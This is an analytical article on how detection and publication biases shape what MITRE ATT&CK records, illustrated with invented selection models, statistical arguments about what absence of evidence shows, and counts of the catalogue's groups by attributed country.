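# Reporting and visibility bias in MITRE ATT&amp;CK

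## What ATT&amp;CK records and how an incident gets into it

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of how intruders behave when they break into computer networks. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, drew up the first version in 2013 and published it in May 2015. Security teams use the catalogue to check which kinds of attack they could detect, plan exercises in which colleagues imitate a known group of attackers, and compare products before buying. Every method has a name and a number, so organisations can also use the catalogue to compare findings on the same attacker.

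ATT&CK's contents come mostly from published accounts of real intrusions, so intrusions that go undetected or unpublished are mostly left out. This creates a bias, because intruders who are good at avoiding detection are more likely to be missing, and their intrusions may differ from the recorded ones. How much the bias matters depends on which attackers an organisation faces. It matters a good deal to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, which must protect their models' weights (the numbers that training produces and that make a model work) from the most capable states.

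MITRE created ATT&CK for research on detecting attackers, not to count every attack. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, a paper on the catalogue's design that they revised in March 2020, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) trace it to FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 inside its own working network. One team there imitated attackers and another tried to detect them. The researchers measured success mainly by how well the defenders detected documented behaviour, so they needed a list of such behaviour. The list could serve that purpose even if it left out a great deal.

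### The parts of an entry

In ATT&CK, a tactic is the intruder's aim at a given moment, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a general method for reaching that aim, and many techniques divide into narrower sub-techniques. A procedure is the specific way one actor carried out a technique in one case. ATT&CK also has entries for groups, software and campaigns. A group is a set of activity, usually persistent and targeted, that analysts track under one name. Software covers malware and "tools", which are programs that defenders and administrators may also use. A campaign is a set of intrusions over a limited period with common targets and aims, and it need not belong to a named group. MITRE added campaigns only in October 2022, according to its *Updates* (2022).

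The catalogue has grown from 96 techniques under nine tactics in its first public release. Version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) date to October, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics for enterprise networks alone. Across enterprise networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems, it holds 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns. Documents from before this year usually list 14 tactics because MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment only in April, according to that month's release notes (MITRE's *Updates*, 2026).

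Strom and colleagues illustrate the structure with a case involving APT28, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The record follows, line by line.

| Line | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Group | APT28 | The actor, under the name that analysts use for it |
| Software | Mimikatz | A publicly available tool that extracts passwords and similar secrets from Windows |
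| Tactic | Credential Access | The aim: to get account names and passwords |
| Technique | OS Credential Dumping | The method: copying credentials out of the operating system |
| Sub-technique | LSASS Memory | The narrower method: reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles log-ins |
| Platform | Windows | The kind of system on which the method works |
| Procedure example | A brief description | How this actor did it |
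| Reference | A public source | The evidence for the claim |

The page for a sub-technique also has advice on detecting and preventing it. A group's page should list only what its members did directly. Actions a program performs by itself belong on the program's page, with a link to the group, so a full profile of the group includes both pages.

ATT&CK's profile of APT28 does not record how often the group used a technique, in what share of its intrusions, or whether it worked. A technique documented once is linked to the group in the same way as one documented a hundred times, apart from the number of references. A group profile is therefore a list of methods that somebody has seen and described at least once.

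ATT&CK can also have gaps within a technique. It has an entry for finding out how a machine's network connection is set up, which is usually done on Windows by running a small program called ipconfig. Strom and colleagues point out that an intruder can get the same details through PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows, so a defender who watches only for ipconfig would miss it. They add that nobody can expect to know all the procedures for a technique in advance. The catalogue may therefore lack a technique, lack the variant that a particular intruder uses, or include both but not link them to the group.

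### From intrusion to entry

A training example shows how many conditions must be met before ATT&CK records an intrusion. *Introducing MITRE ATT&CK for Cyber Threat Intelligence Training* (Pennington, 2024) opens a set of slides for analysts. In the module on raw data, Amy Robertson works through a few commands an intruder typed on a Windows machine. One was ipconfig, and another ran a program called recycler.exe on a file named Shockwave_network.vsdx. Suppose the intruder had got in with a stolen but valid password.

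Somebody must first notice the intrusion, or it never reaches ATT&CK. Whether anyone does depends on which events the victim's security staff and the makers of their products have chosen in advance to log, and which they have set to raise an alarm. Strom and colleagues think it excessive to alert an analyst each time ipconfig runs, because administrators run it all the time. They say much the same of log-ins with valid accounts, which rarely justify an alarm without further context. Both judgements are sensible, but they help this intruder. Strom and colleagues also acknowledge that some techniques may be impossible to detect.

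The victim or a hired response team then investigates for as long as the money and the evidence last, and can miss many of the intruder's steps. In Robertson's example, the recycler.exe command means little until the analyst examines the program and finds that it is the archiving tool RAR under another name. The command's options show that the intruder was compressing and encrypting a file. The file's extension marks it as a Microsoft Visio diagram, so theft is the likely purpose, though the slides give that reading only moderate confidence. If the program had already been gone from the disk, the investigators might have recorded only an unexplained command. Strom and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with process injection, in which an intruder runs code inside a legitimate program. Some traces survive for later examination, but only if the investigators arrive in time.

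Analysts at security companies and in government then decide whether the activity belongs to a group they already track. They often disagree about a group's boundaries, partly because each organisation sees a different portion of the group's activity. MITRE lists the overlapping names on ATT&CK's group pages as best it can. Failure at this stage matters less than failure at the earlier ones, because MITRE can still cite unattributed activity in its description of a technique. But the activity adds nothing to any group profile, so the group responsible looks less versatile than it is.

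Strom and colleagues write that "the vast majority of incidents discovered are not reported publicly." They give no figure or source for this, so it is best taken as the judgement of people who work with such reports for a living. An incident can go unpublished because the victim refuses, a government classifies the case, or a security company, which has commercial reasons to publish some cases and not others, sees no point in writing it up.

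A published report can still contain too little detail about the attackers' behaviour to be used in ATT&amp;CK. Someone who reads only that they "stole sensitive documents", for example, would not learn about recycler.exe. Robertson warns that a narrative report may have lost detail that was in the raw data, and may be too vague to show which technique the intruder used. Analyses of a malware file that nobody ran, registration records for the attackers' servers and lists of targeted industries may all help an investigator, but they often contain no behaviour to catalogue.

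MITRE's staff then choose what to add. *Contribute*, MITRE's current guidance for contributors, says that they cannot add every publicly reported group, campaign or piece of software, and that they give priority to clear public references and broad relevance. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells readers who cannot find a particular group that the team "can only get to so much". The 2020 paper adds tests of quality: whether a source has been reliable before, whether other analysts respect it, whether its reasoning makes unexplained leaps, and whether it has spelling mistakes. MITRE also refuses to base threat intelligence on leaked or classified documents. Because MITRE prefers broad relevance and common behaviour, a rare method that one actor used against one kind of victim is less likely to be added, even if the report on it is good.

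The remaining task is to translate prose into techniques, which Pennington divides into five steps: find the behaviour, research it, decide which tactic it serves, choose the technique or sub-technique, and compare the result with another analyst's. One of his examples is a published sentence about malware that connects to a server at a certain address through a protocol called SOCKS5, on port 1913. The tactic is Command and Control, which covers an intruder's communication with machines under their control. The sentence yields two techniques, one for the kind of protocol and one for the unusual port. The result omits the server's address, which a defender could have blocked immediately.

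Analysts also lose or distort some behaviour at this stage. Pennington compares two analysts' lists; both include the scheduled task and the uncommon port, but they label the communication protocol differently. Where a report is ambiguous between sub-techniques, the analyst should record only the broader technique. Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to assume a technique unless the report states it or there is no other way the activity could have happened. For example, if a report mentions web traffic, the analyst may not assume that it used port 80, the usual port, because intruders sometimes use others. The rule keeps guesses out of the catalogue, but it also means that an intruder's steps can be missing because the report's writer thought them too obvious to mention.

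### Evidence short of a published incident

So far this describes a catalogue of published incidents, which is mostly what ATT&CK is. MITRE's rules of 2020 were looser than that, though. Strom and colleagues distinguish four categories of evidence that can support a technique:

- Reported: public sources describe real intruders using it.
- Reported, non-public: the accounts of its use are confidential, but public sources show that the technique exists.
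- Underreported: intruders are probably using it, but for some reason nobody reports it. There may be circumstantial signs that people cannot collect or share easily, because doing so would expose a source or a method of collection.
- Unreported: no intelligence of any kind, public or private, shows that it is in use. The category may include new methods that researchers have published and that red teams (testers who attack an organisation with its consent) have taken up.

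The last two categories, underreported and unreported, let in behaviour that no published incident supports, and nobody is known to have observed the unreported behaviour in a real attack. MITRE uses its discretion in both cases, judging underreported behaviour by the credibility of the source and unreported behaviour by how useful the technique would be and how likely adversaries are to adopt it. The reasoning was that intruders have often picked up methods from published research.

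This relaxation has a limited effect on the selection. A method can enter as "unreported" only if someone has thought of it and was willing to publish it. A method that one state's engineers have invented and nobody else has discovered fits none of the four categories. The relaxation also applies only to techniques, because each technique in a group's profile should have an open reference. Confidential knowledge that a certain group reads LSASS memory could help to justify an entry for the technique, but it could not put the technique on that group's page. Entries also have no field for the category of evidence. A lack of procedure examples hints that MITRE admitted a technique on its own judgement, but MITRE may instead have cited an unattributed case in the description.

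MITRE's rules seem to have tightened since the paper by Strom and colleagues. MITRE still recommends the paper on its download page as an authoritative source on how the catalogue works, and mentions no later edition there. But according to a July 2026 copy of its guidance for contributors, MITRE now adds only techniques from real operations and rejects hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and anything that only red teams have used. Read literally, that closes the "unreported" category to new entries. It may leave the other non-public categories open, since contributors can send "references or other evidence" of real use.

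MITRE's statements about what it admits are inconsistent. In an August 2026 copy of its FAQ, MITRE still says that it draws on public research into new techniques if they are close to what adversaries commonly do, because such techniques often appear in real attacks soon afterwards. Its contribution page refers readers to the 2020 paper and its four categories. MITRE has most likely moved towards observed behaviour in practice without updating the older texts. It does not mention removing techniques admitted under the older rule in either place, so the current catalogue probably contains techniques admitted under both rules.

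### Visibility bias and reporting bias

MITRE teaches ATT&CK users to expect bias in the data. Pennington distinguishes the biases of people who use the data from those of its sources, most of which are security companies, and he names four source biases.

Availability bias skews a company's reports towards the behaviour it sees regularly in its own casework. A firm whose clients mostly call about ransomware will be quick to recognise the habits of ransomware crews and slower to recognise other behaviour. Analysts who map reports to ATT&CK have a similar bias when they choose techniques they happen to remember.

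Visibility bias is the difference between what sensors pick up and everything that happens. If a company has sensors on its laptops and none on its routers, its account of an intrusion will cover only what the intruder did on laptops. This kind of bias may help explain why, as Strom and colleagues mention, there are fewer reports of persistent intruders on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows. They do not say how much of the difference comes from the attackers' choice of targets and how much from where defenders look.

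Victim bias arises because some victims interest the public more than others, and some are more willing to talk. An intrusion at a foreign ministry may get a long report, while the same intruder's work at a manufacturer that has asked for discretion gets none. Novelty bias favours whatever is new or dramatic. In an invented example from Pennington's slides, the new group APT1338 draws attention, while APT1337, which has featured in many earlier reports, does not. Methods are subject to the same bias, since a group that secretly alters data in transit makes a better story than yet another group that uses PowerShell.

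Victim bias and novelty bias are both forms of reporting bias, the distortion that arises because only some of what investigators see becomes public. Visibility bias arises earlier and affects what investigators see. Availability bias belongs partly to each, since familiarity affects both what an analyst recognises and what a company writes about. Someone who could read every confidential incident file in the world would avoid reporting bias but still have all of the visibility bias, because the files contain only what investigators saw.

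Pennington advises analysts to add other sources to the published ones, including their own organisation's data. This corrects for reporting bias, because an organisation knows about its own unpublished incidents, but it helps with visibility bias only where the organisation's sensors cover something that other people's do not. MITRE's two middle categories of evidence have the same limit. They give weight to what people know or suspect but cannot publish, so they leave out activity that nobody has noticed.

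## A numerical model of how selection distorts the record

An intrusion has to pass several stages before it reaches ATT&CK, but two of them, detection and publication, are enough for a simple model. For any class of actor:

expected reports = operations × chance of detection × chance of publication once detected

Multiplying the two chances gives the reporting chance, which is the chance that an operation ends in a published report. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require counting undetected operations. The example below therefore uses invented numbers for one year's activity by criminals, ordinary state-linked groups and top-tier states (the few with the greatest offensive resources).

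| Class (invented figures) | Operations | Chance of detection | Chance of publication once detected | Expected reports | Share of operations | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 80% | 73% |
| Ordinary state-linked groups | 200 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 18 | 16% | 26% |
| Top-tier states | 50 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4% | 0.7% |

Selection slightly reduces criminals' share of the record, substantially increases the share of ordinary state-linked groups, and cuts the top tier's share more than fivefold. The model produces an average of half a report a year on top-tier states, so about six in ten years would have none.

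In the example, someone who read only the reports would overestimate states' share of operations, since states account for 27% of the reports but 20% of the operations. Their estimate for top-tier states, however, would be far too low, because these states carry out a fifth of all state operations and feature in fewer than 3% of the reports on states.

A class gains share when its reporting chance is above the average for all operations, which is 5.5% here. The reporting chance is 9% for ordinary state-linked groups, 5% for criminals and 1% for the top tier. Criminals are close enough to the average that modest changes to the inputs turn their loss of share into a gain.

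| Change to the example | Criminals | Ordinary state-linked groups | Top-tier states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Criminals' chance of detection rises to 0.9 | 83% | 17% | 0.5% |
| Criminals' chance of publication rises to 0.2 | 84% | 15% | 0.4% |
| State-linked groups' chance of publication falls to 0.1 | 88% | 11% | 0.9% |
| Top tier's chance of publication rises to 1 | 71% | 26% | 3.5% |

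The higher detection rate for criminals is plausible for ransomware, because the attacker has to tell the victim in order to get paid. According to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 44% of the ransomware cases the company investigated in 2025, compared with 10% of other cases. These are shares of detected cases, so they don't give the chance that an intrusion is detected.

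Companies may be more eager to publish top-tier operations, shown in the last row of the table, than the example assumes, because they make good stories, though governments may be more eager to classify them. But even if companies published every top-tier operation they detected, the tier would still fall short of its true 4%, because so few are detected.

### The returning bombers

Security practitioners often explain this bias with a story from the Second World War. The US military wanted to reinforce its aircraft where returning planes had the most hits. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, argued for reinforcing the places without hits, because planes hit there had not come back. Embrace The Red's *Survivorship Bias and Red Teaming*, a blog post for red teamers, sets the picture of the damaged plane beside ATT&CK's matrix of tactics and techniques. BC Security's *Survivorship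 Bias in Threat Emulation* uses the same picture to question how much to infer from the constant reports of PowerShell in attacks.

The analogy captures the main point, that the outcome of an operation affects whether anyone can study it, but it is a weaker guide to what is missing. The air force knew how many planes had taken off, and the lost planes had the same parts as the ones that returned, so a blank area on the diagram was a clue to what had happened to the lost planes. Nobody knows how many intrusions took place. A blank area on the matrix may mean that intruders use a technique unseen or that they don't use it, and some of their methods may not be on the matrix at all. Embrace The Red therefore recommends that experienced testers look for threats outside the matrix as well as in the parts of it that get little attention.

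BC Security also infers that the intruders who escaped were probably doing something different from those who were caught. That follows only if the chance of detection depends on the method. In the example, half of the criminal operations go undetected, and all 500 of these could have used the same methods as the other half against victims who had no monitoring.

Suppose half of the 50 top-tier operations use a method with a 9% chance of detection and the other half use one with a 1% chance. The average is still 5%. About nine in ten of the detected operations would then involve the more visible method, while the undetected operations would split almost evenly between the two. When detection is this rare, the undetected operations resemble the whole population much more closely than the detected ones do.

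The analogy hardly applies to many criminals, as BC Security itself points out. Ransomware groups don't much mind exposure, and they keep using a strain after well-run organisations have learned to detect it, because many other victims have not. Recent figures partly support this. The ransomware brand Akira dates from 2023, yet Google Cloud found its program, which Google calls REDBIKE, in 30% of the ransomware incidents it analysed for 2025.

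However, intruders change some of their tools. BEACON, the backdoor in Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation kit, appeared in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and only 2% in 2025. Those figures cover all types of intruders, but Google Cloud also reports declining use of BEACON and Mimikatz in ransomware cases. Neither source shows that exposure caused the decline.

Mandiant found the backdoor from AdaptixC2, another publicly available testing kit, in 5% of its ransomware cases. An intruder who swaps one such kit for another may still use much the same techniques, so a published account of criminal techniques probably stays useful longer than a list of criminal tools.

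The analogy suits spies better, because they have more reason to hide. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a post that accompanies Mandiant's report, contrasts criminals who aim for immediate impact with espionage groups that settle into unmonitored network devices and use functions already present there. The median espionage intrusion that Mandiant investigated had lasted 122 days before anyone detected it, compared with nine days for ransomware. These figures exclude intrusions that were never detected.

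### Why reweighting fails at the top

Pollsters who reach too few young people give each young respondent more weight. An analyst could try the same with threat reports by dividing the number of reports on each class by the chance that an operation in that class is reported. For criminals in the example, dividing 50 reports by 0.05 gives the correct total of 1,000 operations.

However, the analyst has to estimate the reporting chance, and errors in that estimate matter far more when the chance is small. If the chance of detecting a criminal operation is between 0.4 and 0.6, the corrected count is between about 830 and 1,250, which is good enough for many purposes. If the chance of detecting a top-tier operation is between 0.01 and 0.1, half a report implies between 25 and 250 operations.

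The actual number of reports must be a whole number. An analyst with one report would estimate between 50 and 500 operations. An analyst with no reports, which is the most likely case, would estimate zero whatever the weight. If a state has an undetectable method of access, operations that use it have no chance of being reported. The published record would then be the same whether there were ten such operations or ten thousand, so no weight can recover them.

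Even a correct weight would fix only the count of operations. Weighting one report to represent a hundred operations assumes that the other ninety-nine resembled the reported one, which is probably false when detection depends on the method.

Analysts might be able to estimate the chance of detection from the overlap between sources, much as biologists count animals by capture-recapture. Biologists tag and release one catch, then check what fraction of a later catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), which applies this method to an unrelated problem, gives the simplest version, in which the population is roughly the first catch times the second, divided by the number caught both times. Suppose one security company detects 40 operations and another detects 30, with 12 in common. The first company detected 12 of the second's 30, or 40%, so its own 40 should be about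 40% of the total, which is therefore about 100.

The method assumes that the two samples are independent and that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught. Top-tier operations violate the second assumption because they are designed to avoid detection. If 50 further operations were invisible to both companies, the counts of 40, 30 and 12 would not change, and the estimate would stay at 100 even though the true total was 150. The samples are also unlikely to be independent. According to MITRE's training slides (2024), security companies supply 92% of the reports behind the technique examples for ATT&CK's groups, and companies with similar products on similar machines will tend to miss the same things.

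### What a technique's absence proves

Medical statisticians have worked out how much evidence the absence of an event provides. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, consider a small trial in which no patient suffers a certain side effect. The same reasoning applies to a technique that appears in none of the operations an analyst has studied.

Let π be the true share of operations that use the technique. The chance that it is absent from n operations is then (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of π at which that chance falls to 5%:

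π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With ten operations, the bound is 26%. If a state used a technique in a quarter of its operations, ten complete and representative case files would still have about a 6% chance of containing no trace of it, so an analyst could not quite rule out that rate of use. Carter and Woolson similarly warn doctors not to call a treatment harmless because a few patients were unharmed. With 50 reports, the number on criminals in the example, the bound falls to about 6%, so a technique's absence from those reports is some evidence that criminals rarely use it. For the top tier, ten reports would take 1,000 operations, or twenty years at the example's rate.

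It is doubtful that the files are complete or representative. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for the harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If investigators recognise and record the technique in only half of the cases where the intruder used it, the bound for ten operations doubles to 52%.

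Unrepresentative files are a bigger problem. Suppose the technique helps an intruder hide, so that an operation using it is only a tenth as likely to produce a report as one that doesn't. The intruder could then use it in 78% of operations, yet it would appear in only 26% of the reported ones, the highest share that ten files without the technique can't rule out. As the chance of reporting such operations approaches zero, the upper bound on the technique's use approaches 100%, and its absence from the files is no evidence that it is rarely used.

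The fraction of all operations that produced a report also matters. *Missing data as data* compares two surveys in which nobody reports a burglary, one covering 99% of a population and the other 10%. The first survey is fairly good evidence that burglary is at least rare, if people answer truthfully. With reporting chances of 1% to 9%, the invented record above covers a smaller share than the second survey, so absence from it is even weaker evidence of rarity.

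### Lists, profiles and rankings

How much harm selection does depends on how ATT&CK is used. It does least harm to the bare list of techniques, because one usable report is normally enough for an entry. If criminals use a technique in a tenth of their operations, that is 100 operations a year in the example, and the chance that at least one of them produces a report is over 99%. If top-tier states also use the technique, it is already on the list, even if nobody has ever caught them using it. The list is weakest on techniques that only top-tier states use. If they use one in a tenth of their operations, the chance of a report is about 5% in a given year and roughly 40% over ten years.

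The list also keeps techniques that current reporting leaves out. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that 36% of the techniques in ATT&CK appeared in none of 22 major industry sources.

Selection distorts group profiles more. A report on one group's use of a technique adds nothing to another group's profile, so each profile depends on the few operations by that group that were detected and published, and on analysts attributing them correctly. Some techniques are also harder to see than others. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that techniques used before the break-in, such as researching the victim, have fewer links to groups in ATT&CK because they leave the fewest traces and produce the fewest reports. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the model. If a group's profile lists no Reconnaissance techniques, the most likely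 reason is that nobody observed the group at that stage.

Missing links also make it hard to say what is distinctive about a group. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) found that only 34% of the groups in ATT&CK have a technique that no other group shares. The true figure could be lower, because a technique looks exclusive when nobody has published other groups' use of it, or higher, if investigators miss a group's most unusual methods. MITRE advises against attributing an intrusion based on its techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones.

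Selection distorts rankings of the most common techniques more than anything else, because they depend on the number of reports as well as whether any exist. Suppose intruders use one technique in 300 operations, with a 2% chance that each use is reported, and another in 100 operations, with an 8% chance. The expected numbers of reports are six and eight, so the technique that is three times as common ranks lower. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), which uses ATT&CK data to study how prevalent techniques are, includes the caveat that the data contain only what experts identified and reported.

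Pooling sources reduces bias where some sources record operations that others miss. Splunk's *Zoom. Enhance!* combines the yearly rankings of several organisations with alerts from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs, acknowledges that its frequency data carry the biases of the companies that supplied them, and relies on a large and diverse set of suppliers to reduce the skew. If all the suppliers miss the same operations, more data will make the ranking more precise without correcting it.

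Even within one company, the choice of cases can change the result. Google Cloud puts REDBIKE at 30% of the ransomware incidents it analysed for 2025, while Mandiant, which belongs to Google, puts it at 15% of that year's ransomware-related investigations. The two figures presumably cover different sets of cases. In its slides, MITRE advises analysts to use such data to set priorities among known techniques and to avoid absolute comparisons. This is sensible advice for an organisation worried mainly about ransomware, since most of the reports are about criminals, but an organisation worried about top-tier states would be basing its priorities largely on the behaviour of other attackers.

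## What counts of ATT&CK's own entries show

The model above uses invented operations, but ATT&CK's sources, groups and techniques are public, and anyone can count them. These counts measure the last part of an incident's path into the catalogue, from published report to finished entry, but give only indirect evidence about what happens before a report is published.

### Where the examples come from

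According to Pennington's training slides, 92% of the reports ATT&CK draws on for groups come from security companies, 5% from the press and 3% from governments. The slides carry a 2024 copyright date, but the title slide of the module with these figures is dated November 2020, so the figures may describe an older and smaller catalogue. They are also shares of reports rather than techniques, and one detailed government advisory can contain more techniques than several short company posts.

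The low share for governments matters because intelligence agencies can learn about an operation in ways security companies can't, such as by spying on the people who run it. Little of that knowledge seems to reach ATT&CK as descriptions of behaviour. Governments contribute more to identifying who is behind a group. In a February 2026 copy of its group list, MITRE cites the US indictment of five Russian officers in its description of APT28. For APT29, it cites statements by the US and British governments that blame Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds intrusion. A group's page can therefore combine a government's judgement of who the group is with a company's account of what it did.

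In *Attackers reveal their arsenal*, Rahman and colleagues counted 10,370 uses of techniques in 667 reports that ATT&CK cites, or about 16 per report. Nineteen of the 594 techniques they considered accounted for 37% of those uses. Intruders may rely heavily on those 19, or analysts may recognise them more easily than others. The study can't separate the two explanations.

The catalogue also has many more entries in some areas than in others. MITRE gives separate totals for enterprise networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems in version 20, dated 13 October 2026.

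| Version 20 | Enterprise | Mobile | Industrial | Whole catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 706 | 125 | 104 | 935 |
| Groups | 178 | 20 | 14 | 182 |
| Software | 842 | 128 | 25 | 971 |
| Campaigns | 57 | 3 | 10 | 61 |

The three columns add up to more than 182 because some groups appear in more than one column. All but four of the 182 groups have an enterprise entry, and about one in nine has a mobile entry.

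Some of the eight groups in nine with no mobile entries may still attack phones. MITRE's release notes mention the "visibility limits of Android and iOS", which its new advice on detecting mobile attacks takes into account. If defenders can see less of what happens on a phone than on a laptop, they will publish less about it, and the mobile column will be short even if intruders attack phones often. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from limited visibility and how much from intruders' preferences.

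### Published reports that left little trace

ATT&CK also leaves out much of what companies and governments publish. *Kitten or Panda?* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2026) compares it with Malpedia, another public database that links threat groups to their malware. The detailed counts come from an earlier version of the paper, *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, and cover ATT&CK version 15.1, from 2024.

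| | ATT&CK 15.1 | Malpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 152 | 800 |
| Addresses of source reports | 930 | 15,699 |

ATT&CK had about a fifth as many groups as Malpedia and 6% as many report URLs. Both databases depend on public material, so undetected intrusions can't explain the gap. Most of the gap must come from what each project chooses to include. Some of those choices are reasonable, since a report analysing a piece of malware may belong in a malware database but contain no behaviour that ATT&CK could use. The two projects may also divide the same activity into different numbers of groups. Even so, a group's absence from ATT&CK is weak evidence that nobody has written about it.

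ATT&CK has grown since then, but not enough to change the overall pattern. Version 20 has 30 more groups than version 15.1, an increase of a fifth in two and a half years.

In ATT&CK version 15.1, 388 of the 839 techniques (46%) had no group attached to them. Groups may still use these techniques. MITRE may have documented them on malware pages, through unattributed cases or under its older, looser rules, none of which adds a technique to a group profile. An organisation that prepares only for techniques in group profiles would ignore nearly half the catalogue.

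The researchers also found 470 techniques named in just 122 of ATT&CK's own source reports, about an eighth of the total. ATT&CK's group profiles combined listed only 451 techniques. At least 19 of the 470 were therefore missing from every profile, assuming that the reports used technique numbers that were still current.

Part of this gap may come from MITRE's caution. A company that lists everything its product matched, or everything a piece of malware can do, will produce a longer list than an analyst who records only what the group's members did themselves, so not all of the extra techniques belong on a group's page. But MITRE's staff also have limited time, and anyone who wants to know what a report says about a group has to open it.

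The study's main aim was to find out whether a group's recorded behaviour is distinctive enough to identify it. Software looked much more promising than techniques, because 73% of groups in ATT&CK used at least one program linked to no other group, while 34% had an exclusive technique. In Malpedia, however, only 24% of groups had an exclusive program.

One explanation is that programs, like techniques, can look exclusive only because reports are missing. A database with many more groups and reports will show more programs to be shared. ATT&CK's 73% would then largely reflect how little it records. But the percentages don't prove this. They amount to roughly 111 groups with exclusive software in ATT&CK and 192 in Malpedia, which also has far more groups without exclusive software. Some of those may be obscure groups for which Malpedia lists no software at all.

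Adding more published information still left most groups with nothing exclusive to them. When Saha and colleagues combined the two databases, the share of groups with any exclusive behaviour stayed below 30%. After they added the software flaws that groups had exploited and more techniques from threat reports, 64% of groups still had nothing exclusive. An investigator who matches an unknown intrusion to the nearest profile therefore risks naming the wrong group, particularly if the right one has no profile.

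### Whether criminals are overrepresented

Criminals are a minority of the groups in ATT&CK, even though they carry out most of the operations in the invented example and may well do so in reality.

The table below classifies the 102 groups from admin@338 to Mofang in MITRE's alphabetical February list, using only MITRE's descriptions. A group counts as criminal if MITRE describes it as a money-making, ransomware or extortion operation and doesn't tie it to a state. Any other group is listed under the country MITRE names as its home, nationality or sponsor, even if MITRE qualifies the link with a word such as "suspected" or "likely". A region or language is not enough, so LuminousMoth, which MITRE calls Chinese-speaking, has no country here.

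| Type or attributed country | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 28 | 27% |
| Iran | 13 | 13% |
| North Korea | 7 | 7% |
| Russia | 6 | 6% |
| South Korea | 2 | 2% |
| Lebanon and Vietnam | 1 each | 2% |
| Espionage, no country named | 11 | 11% |
| Criminal | 22 | 22% |
| Mixed or disputed motive | 2 | 2% |
| Type and country both unclear | 9 | 9% |

The criminal share does not depend much on the coding rule. The two mixed cases are Gorgon Group, which has carried out both criminal and targeted attacks, and Cinnamon Tempest, which deploys ransomware but may be after trade secrets. Three of the North Korean groups (APT38, AppleJeus and Contagious Interview) steal money, apparently for the state. Counting these five and all nine unclear groups as criminal would bring the criminal share to only 35% of the 102 groups.

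The first part of the alphabet isn't a random sample, because companies' naming schemes put similar groups next to each other. For example, seven of the 22 criminal groups have names that begin with FIN. The rest of the list could have a different balance, but for criminal groups to be a majority of the 182 in the current release, about 70 of the 80 or so outside this count would have to be criminal.

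MITRE began with groups that researchers suspected of working for states, which helps to explain the result. In version 15, released in April 2024, it deliberately added criminal groups and others that had received little attention. The groups' ID numbers give a rough idea of how the balance has changed. They seem to follow the order in which MITRE added the groups, since those that first appeared in 2023, such as Akira and INC Ransom, have high numbers.

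| Identification numbers | Groups in the count | Criminal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0001 to G0050 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| G0051 to G0143 | 47 | 10 | 21% |
| G1000 and above | 26 | 8 | 31% |

The rise fits MITRE's stated policy, though the numbers are small enough for chance to explain some of it. An increase in criminals' share of the groups from one release to the next may therefore reflect MITRE looking for more criminals rather than criminals becoming more active.

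These counts don't settle whether ATT&CK overrepresents criminals, because they count groups rather than operations. GOLD SOUTHFIELD, which ran the REvil ransomware service and recruited affiliates to carry out the attacks, has one entry for what may have been a great many intrusions by different people. Metador, a suspected espionage group with a limited number of known victims, also has one entry. If criminals account for most intrusions, their 22% share of the groups seriously underrepresents their activity.

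Criminals could still be heavily overrepresented compared with top-tier states. A state that runs 50 operations a year and almost never gets caught might have one short entry or none.

The country totals need similar care. This part of the list has seven entries for North Korea, but MITRE notes that some researchers report all North Korean state activity under one name, Lazarus Group. Some analysts also treat Deep Panda and APT19, both counted as Chinese here, as the same group. For 18 of the 28 Chinese groups, MITRE's description gives only a location or nationality and doesn't tie the group to the Chinese state.

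The concentration stands out despite these problems. China, Iran, North Korea and Russia account for 54 of the 58 non-criminal groups with a named country, and none of the 58 is American or British. It's hard to believe this reflects the real distribution of state operations, given the size of the American and British intelligence services. More likely, security companies detect fewer American and British operations, publish fewer of the ones they detect, or are less willing to name the country responsible.

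A state with the greatest resources can also run simple operations, or leave them to contractors, and investigators are more likely to catch those. The 28 Chinese groups therefore may not all work at the top tier, and a defender can't tell from the country label how much of a state's best work the profiles contain.

### Equation and Lazarus Group

Equation is the closest thing to an American group in the table and is one of its nine unclear cases. Researchers widely link it to the US National Security Agency, but MITRE's description names no country. By contrast, MITRE attributes Lazarus Group to North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau.

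| MITRE's description | Equation | Lazarus Group |
|---|---|---|
| Other names for the group | None | Six |
| Sponsor | None named | Reconnaissance General Bureau |
| Active since | No date | At least 2009 |
| Victims or operations | None named | Sony Pictures in 2014, and links to five other campaigns |
| Abilities | Several remote access tools, zero-day exploits, overwriting the firmware of hard disks | Destructive attacks, espionage and theft, as part of a wider North Korean effort |

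A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't had time to fix. Firmware is the software built into a device, and malicious code there is hard to find and can survive a disk wipe. Two of the three abilities in Equation's description are therefore unusual and expensive. The description doesn't mention the ordinary parts of an intrusion, such as finding the right machine or copying files, although the group must have been able to do them.

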